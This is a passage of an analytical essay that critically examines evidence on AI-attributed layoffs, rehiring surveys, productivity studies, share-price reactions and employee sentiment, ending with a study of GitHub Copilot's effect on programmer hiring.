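Accounts of what Ford did next differ. Hong writes that it hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford had let its veteran engineers go and put 350 back on quality work that month. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) says that Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers over the preceding three years and described the effort in June. Many of them were former employees, but the 350 also include engineers who were promoted and had never left, so the figure is not a count of people who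 lost their jobs to AI and got them back.

The results have been good. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power Initial Quality Study, for the first time in sixteen years. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, put the benefit from lower warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $200 million would be about $570,000 for each of the 350 engineers, far more than most engineers earn in a year.

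Ford says AI was also an important part of the improvement, and nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of the engineers. Still, the case shows how a carmaker that replaces an experienced engineer can save the salary at once but pay for a badly designed part when customers bring in their cars, sometimes years later.

### Salesforce and IBM

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. AI agents were handling about half of its customer conversations. Salesforce also said that it had stopped filling support vacancies and moved hundreds of employees into sales and other work, so it laid off fewer than 4,000 people.

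Salesforce sells the same AI agents to other businesses, which gives it a reason to present the change as a success. An independent check would need to measure how long customers wait, how often they have to ask again and whether they renew their contracts.

IBM may be the best example of a cut that held up. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, and that IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. Illingworth reports that IBM's AI agent for human resources now answers 94% of queries.

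An agent that handles 94% of queries may do a much smaller share of the work, because the queries left to people can take longer. Suppose a department gets 10,000 queries a week. AI answers 9,400 simple ones that used to take staff three minutes each, or 470 hours. The other 600 still take staff 45 minutes each, or 450 hours. AI has therefore saved about 51% of the 920 hours staff used to spend on queries.

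Illingworth also notes that IBM is tripling its graduate hiring. This reverses the cut only if the graduates will answer human resources queries. Otherwise, IBM is spending money on other work, as a company would hope to do after successfully automating a department.

### Block

The layoffs at Block, the payments company that cut about 40% of its staff in early 2026, are harder to judge. Klarna and IBM automated specific work that they could count, whereas Block cut jobs across the company and said AI tools would let smaller teams do more.

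Revenue per employee is a misleading way to check this. If a company cuts 40% of its staff and its revenue stays the same, revenue per employee rises by 67% whether or not AI does anything. Most of a payments company's revenue comes from products it has already built, and customers will keep using them for a while even if nobody improves them. A fairer test would compare Block's growth, outages and new products with those of similar companies over two or three years, but less than one year has passed since the cut.

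### The claim that a third of companies rehired

Two surveys produced figures of about a third, but they measured different things.

Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed American hiring managers. Of those whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI, 32% said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles, according to Hong. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) had reported 29% in June, from a Robert Half survey of 2,000 hiring managers. The rate was highest in finance, at 44%. TechSpot describes the 29% as a share of all the companies surveyed, and Illingworth applies the 32% to American managers in general. Both omit that the figures cover only organisations that had cut jobs because of AI.

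The managers' reasons matter as much as the total. In the survey Hong describes, 40% said the jobs needed institutional knowledge that AI could not replace, and 38% said the jobs needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited increased business demand. If an insurer replaced ten clerks with software and later hired four because it had won new customers, it would count as having reinstated jobs, even if the software worked perfectly.

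Careerminds, an outplacement firm, surveyed 600 human resources professionals whose organisations had laid people off (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that, among organisations that had made layoffs because of AI, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Together, these groups make up the "two thirds" in *The AI Boomerang* (Barrientos). Barrientos writes that companies were rehiring the same employees, but Tilo's figures are for roles, which a company can fill with someone new.

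The Careerminds result implies much more rehiring than Robert Half's. Even if every organisation were at the bottom of its range, the average organisation would have refilled about 26% of the jobs it cut. Robert Half's 32% includes every company that reinstated even one position.

ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* reports that a third of British technology leaders surveyed the year before had cut staff in favour of AI and later regretted it. The article does not name the survey, so readers can't check whether the figure covers everyone who had cut staff or only those who also regretted it.

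Robert Half earns fees when employers hire, and Careerminds sells services to employers that are laying people off, so both firms benefit from publicity about layoffs that went wrong.

### The claim that half did

The claim about half of companies combines results from an opinion survey with forecasts. Orgvue, which sells software for planning a company's structure, asked business leaders about AI in 2025. Of the 39% who said they had made AI-related cuts, 55% admitted they had made the wrong decision, according to Holloway, content director at the human resources association WorldatWork. That is about 21% of all the leaders surveyed.

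According to TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses who replaced workers with AI regret their decision*, Orgvue's chief executive, Oliver Shaw, said it was reckless to dismiss employees without a clear plan for changing the workforce. Orgvue makes software for planning such changes.

TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* reports that the research firm Forrester also puts the share of employers who regret laying people off for AI at 55%. Holloway cites Orgvue and Forrester as separate support for the same point. But Forrester's report came later and gives the same number, so Forrester may have been repeating Orgvue's result, in which case both claims rest on one survey.

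Forrester's other figure is a forecast that employers will quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs. TechSpot correctly presents it as a forecast in its article, but the subheading says that studies "find" up to 50% of companies rehiring or expressing regret.

In February 2026, Gartner made a narrower forecast that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027 under different job titles. In the accompanying survey, only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount while adopting AI. If the forecast were right for that group, about 10% of the organisations surveyed would rehire.

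Gartner's October announcement predicts that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI, but it doesn't explain how Gartner reached that number or report what has happened so far (Gartner, 2026). The survey it cites, of 297 chief human resources officers, was about workforce planning. The headline makes the prediction conditional on organisations not overhauling their planning, and Gartner offers a new framework for that overhaul. Gartner analyst Tori Paulman told Computerworld that the figure would be closer to 40% at large enterprises, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

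### The 19% of American workers

SHL, which sells employee assessment tests, published the claim about workers in October 2026. The research firm Propeller Insights ran the online survey for SHL in June and July, with 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. In the American group, 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to come back, compared with 13% in the British group and 16% overall.

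Fortune's headline on Hong's article describes this as nearly 20% of American workers *replaced by AI*, but the figure is a share of everyone in the American sample, as the article itself says. We can't tell from SHL's figure what share of replaced workers were invited to return. If 30% of the sample had lost a job to AI, for example, the share would be 64%.

The correct reading is hard to believe as an estimate for the whole country. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19.1% of them would be over 30 million people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 214,000 job cuts attributed to AI from 2023 to November 2026. That count misses many small layoffs, but even if every replaced worker had been asked back, the true number of cuts would have to be more than 140 times as high to match the survey.

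Some respondents may have counted a lost freelance contract or a change of duties as being replaced. Others may have answered carelessly, as is common in online surveys. The 5% margin of error that CNBC reported doesn't account for either problem. SmarterArticles adds that respondents could report only what they had been told about why their job ended, and that an invitation to return is not a completed rehire.

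SHL's result may still be useful as a sign that such reversals happen, and its questions about the terms of a return are more informative. But the 19% is a worse summary than Bussewitz's conclusion that it is hard to know how common these reversals are.

### Employment records

Visier, which sells workforce analytics software, analysed employee records covering 2.4 million people at 142 companies. It found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent increase that Visier could not explain.

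These records are more reliable than managers' memories, but they include layoffs for every reason and end before most of the AI-attributed cuts of 2026. They also don't show when a company fills a job with a different person. Some rehiring would have happened without AI, so the stable rate since 2018 is a useful baseline, and a company that takes back 5% of its laid-off employees is not unusual.

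Job advertisements can show some of the hiring that Visier misses. Lacey Kaelani, chief executive of the job search engine Metaintro, told The Washington Times (2026) that companies were reposting junior jobs similar to ones they had eliminated six to 12 months earlier. She described a surge, but the article gives no count.

### How the figures can differ so much

An example with invented numbers shows how one set of events can produce most of these percentages. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies each cut ten jobs because of AI, or 4,000 in total. Managers at 220 of the 400 companies regret the cuts, and 120 of the 400 refill five jobs each. Of those 600 refilled jobs, 200 go to people who were laid off.

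| What a survey could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with AI cuts that regret them | 220 of 400 | 55% |
| All companies that made AI cuts and regret them | 220 of 1,000 | 22% |
| Companies with AI cuts that refilled any jobs | 120 of 400 | 30% |
| All companies that refilled jobs cut because of AI | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Eliminated jobs that companies refilled | 600 of 4,000 | 15% |
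| Laid-off people who returned | 200 of 4,000 | 5% |

A journalist could accurately report in a headline that 55% of companies got their AI layoffs wrong, or that 95% of the people laid off never came back.

Companies can also regret their cuts without refilling any of the jobs, as at least 100 do in this example. A manager might regret a layoff because it damaged morale, was badly handled or cut the wrong jobs. Another might rehire without regret because they expected from the start to need a few people back.

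### What rehiring says about the return

Rehiring shows that a company cut some jobs it later wanted to fill. The layoffs as a whole may still save money, depending on how many people return, when they return and what they cost. In the earlier example of a team of 100, the company cut 30 jobs, rehired 10 people at mid-year and was still ahead after two years. It could have rehired 15, half of those it let go, and still made a small gain, not counting lost output. A company could therefore fit Forrester's forecast and still make money on its layoffs.

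The evidence on the cost of rehiring workers is mixed. Hale (2026) warns in *'Their relationship with the company could be permanently altered'* that rehiring could be expensive, and Gartner expects it often to cost more. In SHL's survey, 51% of the workers who had been asked back wanted a substantial pay increase, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their role. Only 8% would refuse to return on any terms. Employers may agree to pay less than these workers would ask for.

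Forrester, by contrast, expects the jobs to return offshore or at significantly lower wages. Both could happen, depending on the job. A company that needs a particular engineer back has little room to bargain, but if it needs any competent call-centre agent, it can hire one in a cheaper country. It may then save money on the agent's job even though AI failed to do it.

Barrientos reports that a third of employers spent more on restaffing than they had saved with AI. If that is right, up to two thirds did not, so even companies that reconsidered their cuts did not necessarily lose all their savings by rehiring.

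A lack of rehiring is equally weak evidence that a cut succeeded. Suppose a software company lays off a fifth of its support team, and a fifth of its customers leave because service gets worse. The remaining staff can handle the remaining requests, so the company never needs to hire anyone back.

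## Productivity figures, share prices and staff reactions

Most executives surveyed at the end of 2025 said that AI had not yet changed their company's productivity or headcount. Investors have on average barely reacted to AI layoffs, while employees have reacted badly. Ma, the business professor who studied managers' tone on earnings calls, thinks these facts are connected because layoffs make the remaining staff fear AI, and companies then lose the productivity they bought it for. The evidence for his explanation is weaker than the evidence for the separate facts.

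### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives reported how adopting AI had affected their company's number of employees over the past three years, and its productivity, measured as sales per employee. They chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%.

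| | No effect on employment | Average effect on employment | No effect on productivity | Expected productivity gain over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | over 90% | about 0 | 89% | 1.4% |

The average productivity gain was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. Executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, including a 0.7% fall in employment. British executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce thought that roughly two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

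This sample is probably better than Gartner's. Three central banks and an Australian university ran the surveys, and over the past decade the American and British panels' answers about sales and employment have closely followed the national statistics. But 31% of the companies did not use AI. If none of those reported an effect, about one in six of the companies that used AI reported some change in productivity. Executives may also have chosen "no effect" when they thought the effect was tiny.

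The 90% in Ma's headline, which he credits to an Atlanta Federal Reserve study, almost certainly comes from this survey. The Atlanta Fed ran the American part of the survey, and both it and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published the paper by Yotzov and colleagues in their own series. Anyone who cites an NBER study and an Atlanta Fed study for this figure is probably counting the same executives twice. An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues put the share at "over 80%", so both figures are in circulation.

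A second survey that the Atlanta Fed helped to run found larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 American finance executives. The main part of the survey ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026).

The executives estimated how much AI had changed their company's revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get the implied change in productivity. If AI raised revenue by 1% and reduced employment by 0.5%, for example, the implied gain would be 1.5%. The average gain was 0.6% in 2025, and executives expected 1.8% in 2026.

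The executives also estimated the change in output per worker directly, and these estimates were much higher than the ones implied by their revenue and employment answers. Their direct estimates for 2025 were close to the 1.8% implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the gains executives see don't yet appear in revenue, partly because staff are still spending time learning and experimenting. They also acknowledge that optimism can influence survey answers. For example, an executive may see AI write a report in ten minutes but overlook the hour someone spends correcting it.

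The median company with at least 500 employees expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, about 0.3% of a loaded cost of $80,000 per employee. A large company-wide effect from such modest spending would have been surprising.

### Cutting labour costs as a reason to buy AI

Baslandze and colleagues also asked companies why they had invested in AI. Companies that considered new or better products a very important reason had productivity growth 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other companies, after allowing for their other reasons and their sector. The difference was the same for reaching or serving customers better, but only 0.2 points for reducing labour costs.

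This resembles Poitevin's view that the best returns come from growth. But the margin of error on the 0.2 points is about 0.8 points either way, so the true difference could be as large as the one for new products. Cutting labour costs also mattered somewhat more at larger companies, which are more like those Gartner surveyed. And the question was about why companies bought AI, which doesn't show whether they cut jobs, since some may buy it to save labour without cutting anyone and others may lay people off in the same year they buy it to improve their products.

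In a widely reported forecast, Baslandze and colleagues also used the survey to estimate that AI would reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. Half of the executives surveyed said AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities, 44% named some that it would replace, and 6% were unsure.

*CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) describes the 44% as companies planning AI job cuts, but a company can hand a role to AI and give the employee other work. The "9x" compares the 502,000 with the 55,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The 502,000 is an expected change in headcount, which companies can achieve partly by not filling vacancies, while the 55,000 counts announced cuts.

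### What company accounts show

Several studies have found gains in companies' accounts. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used the accounts of 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. They had a language model search transcripts of earnings calls for statements that the company was using or investing in AI, and counted a company as an adopter once it made such statements two quarters in a row. They matched each of 1,296 adopters with a similar company in the same sector that never became one.

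The table shows how adopters' yearly growth differed from that of their matches, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors.

| | Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | After its release |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 ± 0.8 | −0.7 ± 0.6 |
| Revenue | −1.8 ± 1.4 | +0.7 ± 1.6 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 ± 1.3 | +1.6 ± 1.7 |

Adopters first fell behind on revenue per employee, then pulled ahead, though the later gain narrowly misses statistical significance. Rice and Guerrini interpret the change as a J-curve, in which a company first pays for data, software and training and benefits later.

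About half of the later gain comes from slower employment growth, and the estimated difference in revenue alone is well within its margin of error. The two periods also draw on different adopters, because companies that adopted AI in 2023 cannot contribute a result for 2018. A company that was planning to restructure anyway may have started talking about AI at the same time, and matching companies on their past accounts cannot correct for this.

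Rice and Guerrini list earlier studies in which AI investment raised sales, employment or productivity, often through new products. But Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard that found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Danish workplaces up to 2024. Angelo reports that the Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker told clients in March 2026 that there was still no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the American economy.

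These results can all be true at the same time. If support is a twentieth of a company's work, an assistant that makes support agents 15% more productive adds 0.75% to the company's productivity. That gain would be valuable, but an executive could easily miss it.

None of these data cover the agents released in 2026. In August, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) repeated their conclusion in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that the gains come mainly from innovation and demand, but they used the survey from late 2025. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, which should show whether the gains executives expected have arrived.

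### How to measure investors' reactions

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, so in principle it can register the value of a layoff long before the accounts do. The usual measure is the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement that the market as a whole does not explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the share's return on the day of the announcement and Rₘ is the market's. α is the share's typical return on a day when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from the months before the announcement. If α is zero and β is 1.2, we would expect the share to rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it rises only 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%.

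A single abnormal return is weak evidence, because other news about the company may have come out on the same day. Cisco, for example, announced nearly 4,000 job cuts on the day it reported record quarterly revenue, according to Arab Times (2026). Nobody can tell from that day's share price what investors thought of the cuts. Averaging over many announcements reduces this problem, unless companies usually announce layoffs alongside good results, or usually alongside bad ones.

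### Ma's near-zero average

Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American listed companies over five years. The average share-price return around the AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements had a negative or near-zero return. Block was an exception, as its shares jumped. Ma's article does not give the exact average, its margin of error or the number of days over which they measured returns.

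Ma takes the muted response as a sign that layoffs have large hidden costs. That is possible, but there are at least three other explanations.

Investors may have expected the savings before the layoffs. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt and others, which found that companies whose workforces were highly exposed to AI gained about 5% in value relative to other companies in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022. If share prices already reflected the labour costs that AI might save, a later layoff would only confirm what investors expected.

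A layoff may also reveal bad news. Suppose investors think a layoff will add 3% to a company's value, but also take it as a sign that sales are weaker than they had thought, which lowers the value by 3%. The share price stays the same even though the layoff itself is worth making.

Many layoffs are too small to matter to investors. A company that cuts 300 jobs costing $100,000 each saves $30 million a year. If investors value each dollar of yearly saving at $10, the cut is worth $300 million, or 0.6% of the value of a $50 billion company.

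The near-zero average is therefore good evidence that executives can't reliably raise the share price by announcing an AI layoff, but much weaker evidence about whether the layoffs pay off.

### The count of 23 companies

CNBC's figures look far worse for companies that cut jobs. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026) reports that CNBC tracked 23 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that had linked layoffs to AI. On 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day they announced the layoffs, by an average of about 25%. Nike was down about 35% since January and Salesforce about 32% since September 2025. Market Briefs also mentions a 54% fall at Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace that is not in the S&P 500.

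Thirteen out of 23 is close to an even split. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 would fall about a third of the time. The 25% figure also leaves out the other ten companies. If those had risen by 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

The larger problem is that CNBC did not compare the shares with a benchmark. If shares in similar software companies had also fallen by 30% since September, Salesforce would have done only slightly worse than its competitors. Some of the ten companies whose shares rose may also have lagged behind the market, which had been reaching record highs, according to Market Briefs.

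In the eight months after a layoff announcement, a share price also responds to several sets of results, new products and changes in the economy. Market Briefs mentions tariffs and the costs of the Iran war. The Taiwanese site TechNews, in *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), nevertheless presents the falls as investors' reaction to the layoffs.

Market Briefs also quotes Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School, who points out that if every company uses AI to cut costs, none gains an advantage. His argument is related to the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but simpler. If competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers, a company's shares may not rise even though the AI works and the company would be worse off without it.

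### Goldman Sachs' analysis

Goldman Sachs analysts looked at share-price reactions closer to the announcement. They found that shares fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies attributed to automation or restructuring, according to Particle.news' summary, *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*. The summary does not say whether the 2% is an abnormal return.

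Share prices fell more steeply when companies spoke of restructuring, even though the headline's explanation is AI. We would expect this if investors were reacting to signs of trouble. Investors also had reason to worry about these companies' slower profit growth and rising debt.

Goldman Sachs found a 2% fall and Ma found an average of about zero, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Ma studied five years of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, while the Goldman Sachs sample included ordinary restructuring. Neither result is close to a 25% fall.

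### How employees react to layoffs

Employees' opinions of their company clearly get worse after layoffs of any kind. The best figures come from Martin (2025), an economist at the employer review site Glassdoor. *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow* compares 298,314 reviews from before and after 304 layoffs that took place at 197 companies between March 2021 and April 2025.

The average rating fell by 0.13 stars out of five in the six months after a layoff. Current employees' ratings fell by 0.16 stars, and by more at companies that had been highly rated. At the pace of recovery in the second year, current employees' ratings would take 32 months to return to their earlier level. Words related to anxiety appeared 67% more often in the first year and 90% more often in the second.

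Part of the fall in the overall average comes from a change in who writes reviews. Former employees wrote 26% of them before the layoffs and 33% afterwards, and their ratings are about half a star lower than current employees'. That shift alone would reduce the average by about 0.035 stars, a quarter of the total fall. It can't explain the fall in current employees' ratings, though a layoff may also prompt the unhappier ones to write reviews.

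Martin estimates that disengagement and resignations cost these companies 5.2% of their payroll in the first year. In the earlier example of a team of 100 that loses 30 people, 5.2% of the cost of the remaining 70 is about $290,000, nearly half of the first-year gain of $600,000. The true cost could be quite different, because the estimate depends heavily on ratings and job searches on Glassdoor, which sells services to employers that want to improve their reputation. But even a cost of a few percent would substantially reduce the gain from a layoff like this one.

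### Ma's argument about AI

Ma argues that the damage is greater when the company blames AI for job cuts, because the remaining employees have to use the technology they think led to their colleagues' layoffs. He and his colleagues used over 20 million Glassdoor reviews, according to Business Insider's *CEOs Cite AI for Job Cuts While Urging Worker Adoption* (2026). The article describes Lis Cooper, a data analyst in Melbourne who left a job because using the company's AI tools felt like contributing to a replacement.

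Ma concludes from two findings that AI layoffs reduce productivity by turning employees against AI. Employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative when their company announced AI layoffs, and companies whose employees were more positive about AI were more productive. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, he says the second finding "basically means the negative sentiment by employees is hurting productivity".

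A correlation between sentiment and productivity can arise in several ways, so it does not necessarily show that one causes the other. In these articles, Ma does not give the size of either effect or say which other differences between companies he allowed for.

Bad software could cause both complaints and low productivity. If an insurer buys an AI tool that makes frequent mistakes, its claims handlers will complain about it and also get less done. Their complaints would predict low productivity without causing it. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. At companies where leaders talked about AI more than they put it into practice, 27.5% of reviews that mentioned AI were negative, compared with 7.2% at companies where the reverse was true.

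Falling sales can also distort comparisons between companies, because they reduce revenue per employee and worry staff whatever the company does with AI. Comparing the same company before and after a layoff would remove some of the differences between companies, but it would not isolate the layoff's effect if sales began to fall at the same time.

Ma also suggests that AI layoffs explain why about 90% of executives have seen no gain in productivity. This is unlikely, because more than 90% of executives in the same survey said AI had not changed how many people they employed. Most of the companies without a gain therefore had not cut jobs because of AI. Layoffs elsewhere may still have frightened their staff, but no single employer could solve that problem by avoiding layoffs.

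### Who writes about AI on Glassdoor

Glassdoor found that 53% of comments about AI in its company reviews in 2026 were negative, according to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. The positive share fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026. Employees choose whether to review their company and whether to mention AI, so the reviews are a poor guide to how many people fear it. Many more people mention AI now than in 2019, so the figures for the two years come from different groups of reviewers.

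The same report qualifies Ma's finding that job security is the dominant concern. Fear of replacement was the most common complaint, but it appeared in only 20% of the critical comments. Another 14% were complaints about being forced to use AI, and 13% were about AI distracting the company from its main business. The two results are compatible because Ma ranked topics by how negative the comments were, and job security may anger people most even if most of them complain about other things.

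Employees who were surveyed sounded less worried than those who volunteered their opinions. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American employees in December 2025, who on average expected AI to increase employment at their own company by 0.5% over the next three years. In early 2026, about 19% of American workers told Gallup that technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. That is a lot of workers, but it doesn't support Ma's remark to Business Insider that most employees are resisting AI because they fear losing their jobs.

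Gallup's data also allow a better test of what fear does. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, by Makridis, followed the same workers between 2023 and 2026. When workers thought they might lose their job to technology, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they did not, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. The study compared each worker with themselves, so a pessimistic personality cannot explain the result. A bad year at work still could, since it might make someone both less engaged and more afraid. Makridis did not measure output.

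An employer that avoids AI layoffs could still have frightened staff. Makridis found that frequent users of AI were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear rises with hours of use, especially among people who use AI for the core of their job, and well before anyone is laid off. Management seems to make a difference, as the link between frequent use and fear was much weaker among workers who felt respected or thought their organisation cared about them.

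This finding also partly supports Ma's case. If heavy use of AI causes both fear and higher output, the most worried workforces should tend to be the most productive. Ma found the opposite, so either fear or something else, such as bad software or falling sales, lowers productivity enough to outweigh the effect of heavy use.

### Older research on layoffs

Layoffs disappointed companies long before AI. Martin calls the research on layoffs and company performance mixed, but says it typically shows no improvement, especially when companies make layoffs badly or for the wrong reasons. He quotes the psychologist Wayne Cascio, who wrote in 2005 that morale is often the first thing to suffer when companies downsize, and that the remaining employees become self-absorbed and risk-averse.

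Fortune (2026) reports that some chief executives link layoffs to AI partly because they expect this to push the remaining staff to adopt the technology. Hans De Witte, an emeritus professor of work psychology at KU Leuven in Belgium, told the magazine that there was massive evidence against this belief and that "insecurity leads to lower performance".

Someone who knew the older research would therefore have predicted roughly Gartner's result without knowing anything about AI. The older studies share one of the survey's weaknesses, since struggling companies are more likely to cut jobs. Martin's figures on staff reactions also come mostly from layoffs unrelated to AI, since employers attributed few cuts to AI before the middle of 2025.

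AI layoffs could be worse than ordinary ones because the company often needs more from the remaining staff. Besides doing their jobs, they have to learn the software, correct it and explain to its developers how the work is done, and they have little reason to do this well if they expect to be laid off next. Researchers could test this by comparing AI layoffs with other layoffs of the same size at similar companies. If Ma is right, the AI layoffs should hurt productivity more, especially where the software depends on employees' help. Resentment should do much less harm to a booking system that runs without them.

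## Choosing between layoffs, slower hiring and higher output

A company can use the time AI saves to lay people off, to let its staff shrink by attrition (not replacing people who leave), or to keep everyone and produce more. Many companies will combine these.

### What favours each choice

Whether a company should shrink depends largely on demand. If customers want more than it can supply, it can keep its staff and sell the extra output, which was the better choice in the earlier example of a 100-person team. Lower prices can also create demand. Angelo reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to lead to more jobs because of the Jevons paradox. This 19th-century idea explains why demand for coal grew as steam engines became more efficient.

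The paradox holds only if buyers increase their purchases enough. If AI lets each employee produce 25% more, a company can produce the same output with 20% fewer people, so it needs extra staff only if it can sell over 25% more. A translation agency might manage that by cutting its prices, but an insurer's claims department can't.

When demand is flat, the choice between layoffs and attrition depends mainly on turnover, the share of employees who leave each year. Suppose a software company has 200 support staff with a loaded cost of $80,000 each, and AI frees the equivalent of 20 posts. If S posts are surplus and D people leave each year, attrition removes the surplus in S/D years, and the average surplus post lasts half that long. With a yearly cost of w per person, waiting costs the company

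w × S / (2D)

for each surplus post. The table gives the total for all 20.

| Turnover | People who leave each year | Time to lose 20 posts | Pay for surplus posts until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 4 months | $0.27 million |
| 15% | 30 | 8 months | $0.53 million |
| 5% | 10 | 2 years | $1.60 million |

Severance of $20,000 each would cost $0.4 million, so attrition is cheaper if turnover is above 20%. At 15%, attrition costs slightly more than a layoff but avoids frightening the remaining staff. At 5%, a layoff saves $1.2 million, or less if the surplus employees can do useful work until they leave.

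A company that shrinks by attrition can't choose who leaves. It may lose its most experienced people, or those who handle the requests AI can't, and then have to move others into their places. People also resign less when other employers are hiring less, so attrition is slowest when many companies want to shrink.

A hiring freeze is easier to reverse than a layoff, though new employees still need months to learn the job. Keeping everyone leaves the most options open, since the company can still shrink later and will have lost only the wages paid in the meantime. This flexibility matters more when AI is improving fast. A company that lays off its writers and keeps people to check the AI's writing may find a year later that it needs little checking. Fast improvement is also a reason to be careful about hiring people for tasks that AI may soon take over.

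### What companies did after adopting GitHub Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, published in November 2026, provides the best evidence on how companies make this choice. Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research studied 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38% of American programmers. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding assistant.

Comparing companies that adopted Copilot with those that didn't would be misleading, because adopters were larger and had hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom. Someone could use the data to argue that AI destroys jobs or creates them, because after late 2022 adopters' technical hiring fell by 10% relative to other companies', while their technical headcount rose by almost 7%.

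Raymond and Dillon therefore used a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide companies into groups almost at random. All the companies already stored their code on GitHub, and their contracts came up for review on dates set before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. A large company needs its lawyers, security staff and buyers to approve new software, and a contract review already brings them together. A company with a February review was likely to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a November review, and this timing had little to do with how many programmers it needed.

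A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for a review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. So among 100 similar companies that have been reviewed, about 20 have Copilot only because of the review. If the other 80 hired as they would have anyway, those 20 account for the whole fall, and their hiring must have dropped by about five times 7.6%, or 38%. Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's effect this way but use logarithms, which gives a drop of 34% in monthly hiring and 29% in quarterly hiring.

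The 29% fall means that these companies hired about 39 technical workers a quarter instead of 55, not that hiring fell by another 29% every quarter. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% estimate is more reliable, since its interval narrowly excludes zero.

Two checks make it less likely that something else caused the fall. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. After the later reviews, companies hired as many accountants as before, so general hiring freezes are an unlikely explanation.

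Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in separations. They estimated a rise of 2.9% but could not rule out one of up to about 12%. Because separations include resignations, a drop in resignations could also have hidden some extra layoffs. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the fall in hiring was in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Companies that adopted Copilot because of a review hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers per quarter, with no detectable decline for experienced ones. But they became choosier about experienced engineers. Those hired after a review had finished their first degree about 1.3 years earlier than those hired before, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding work comes in separate pieces that are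 easy to hand to AI, whereas experienced engineers combine coding with design and judgment.

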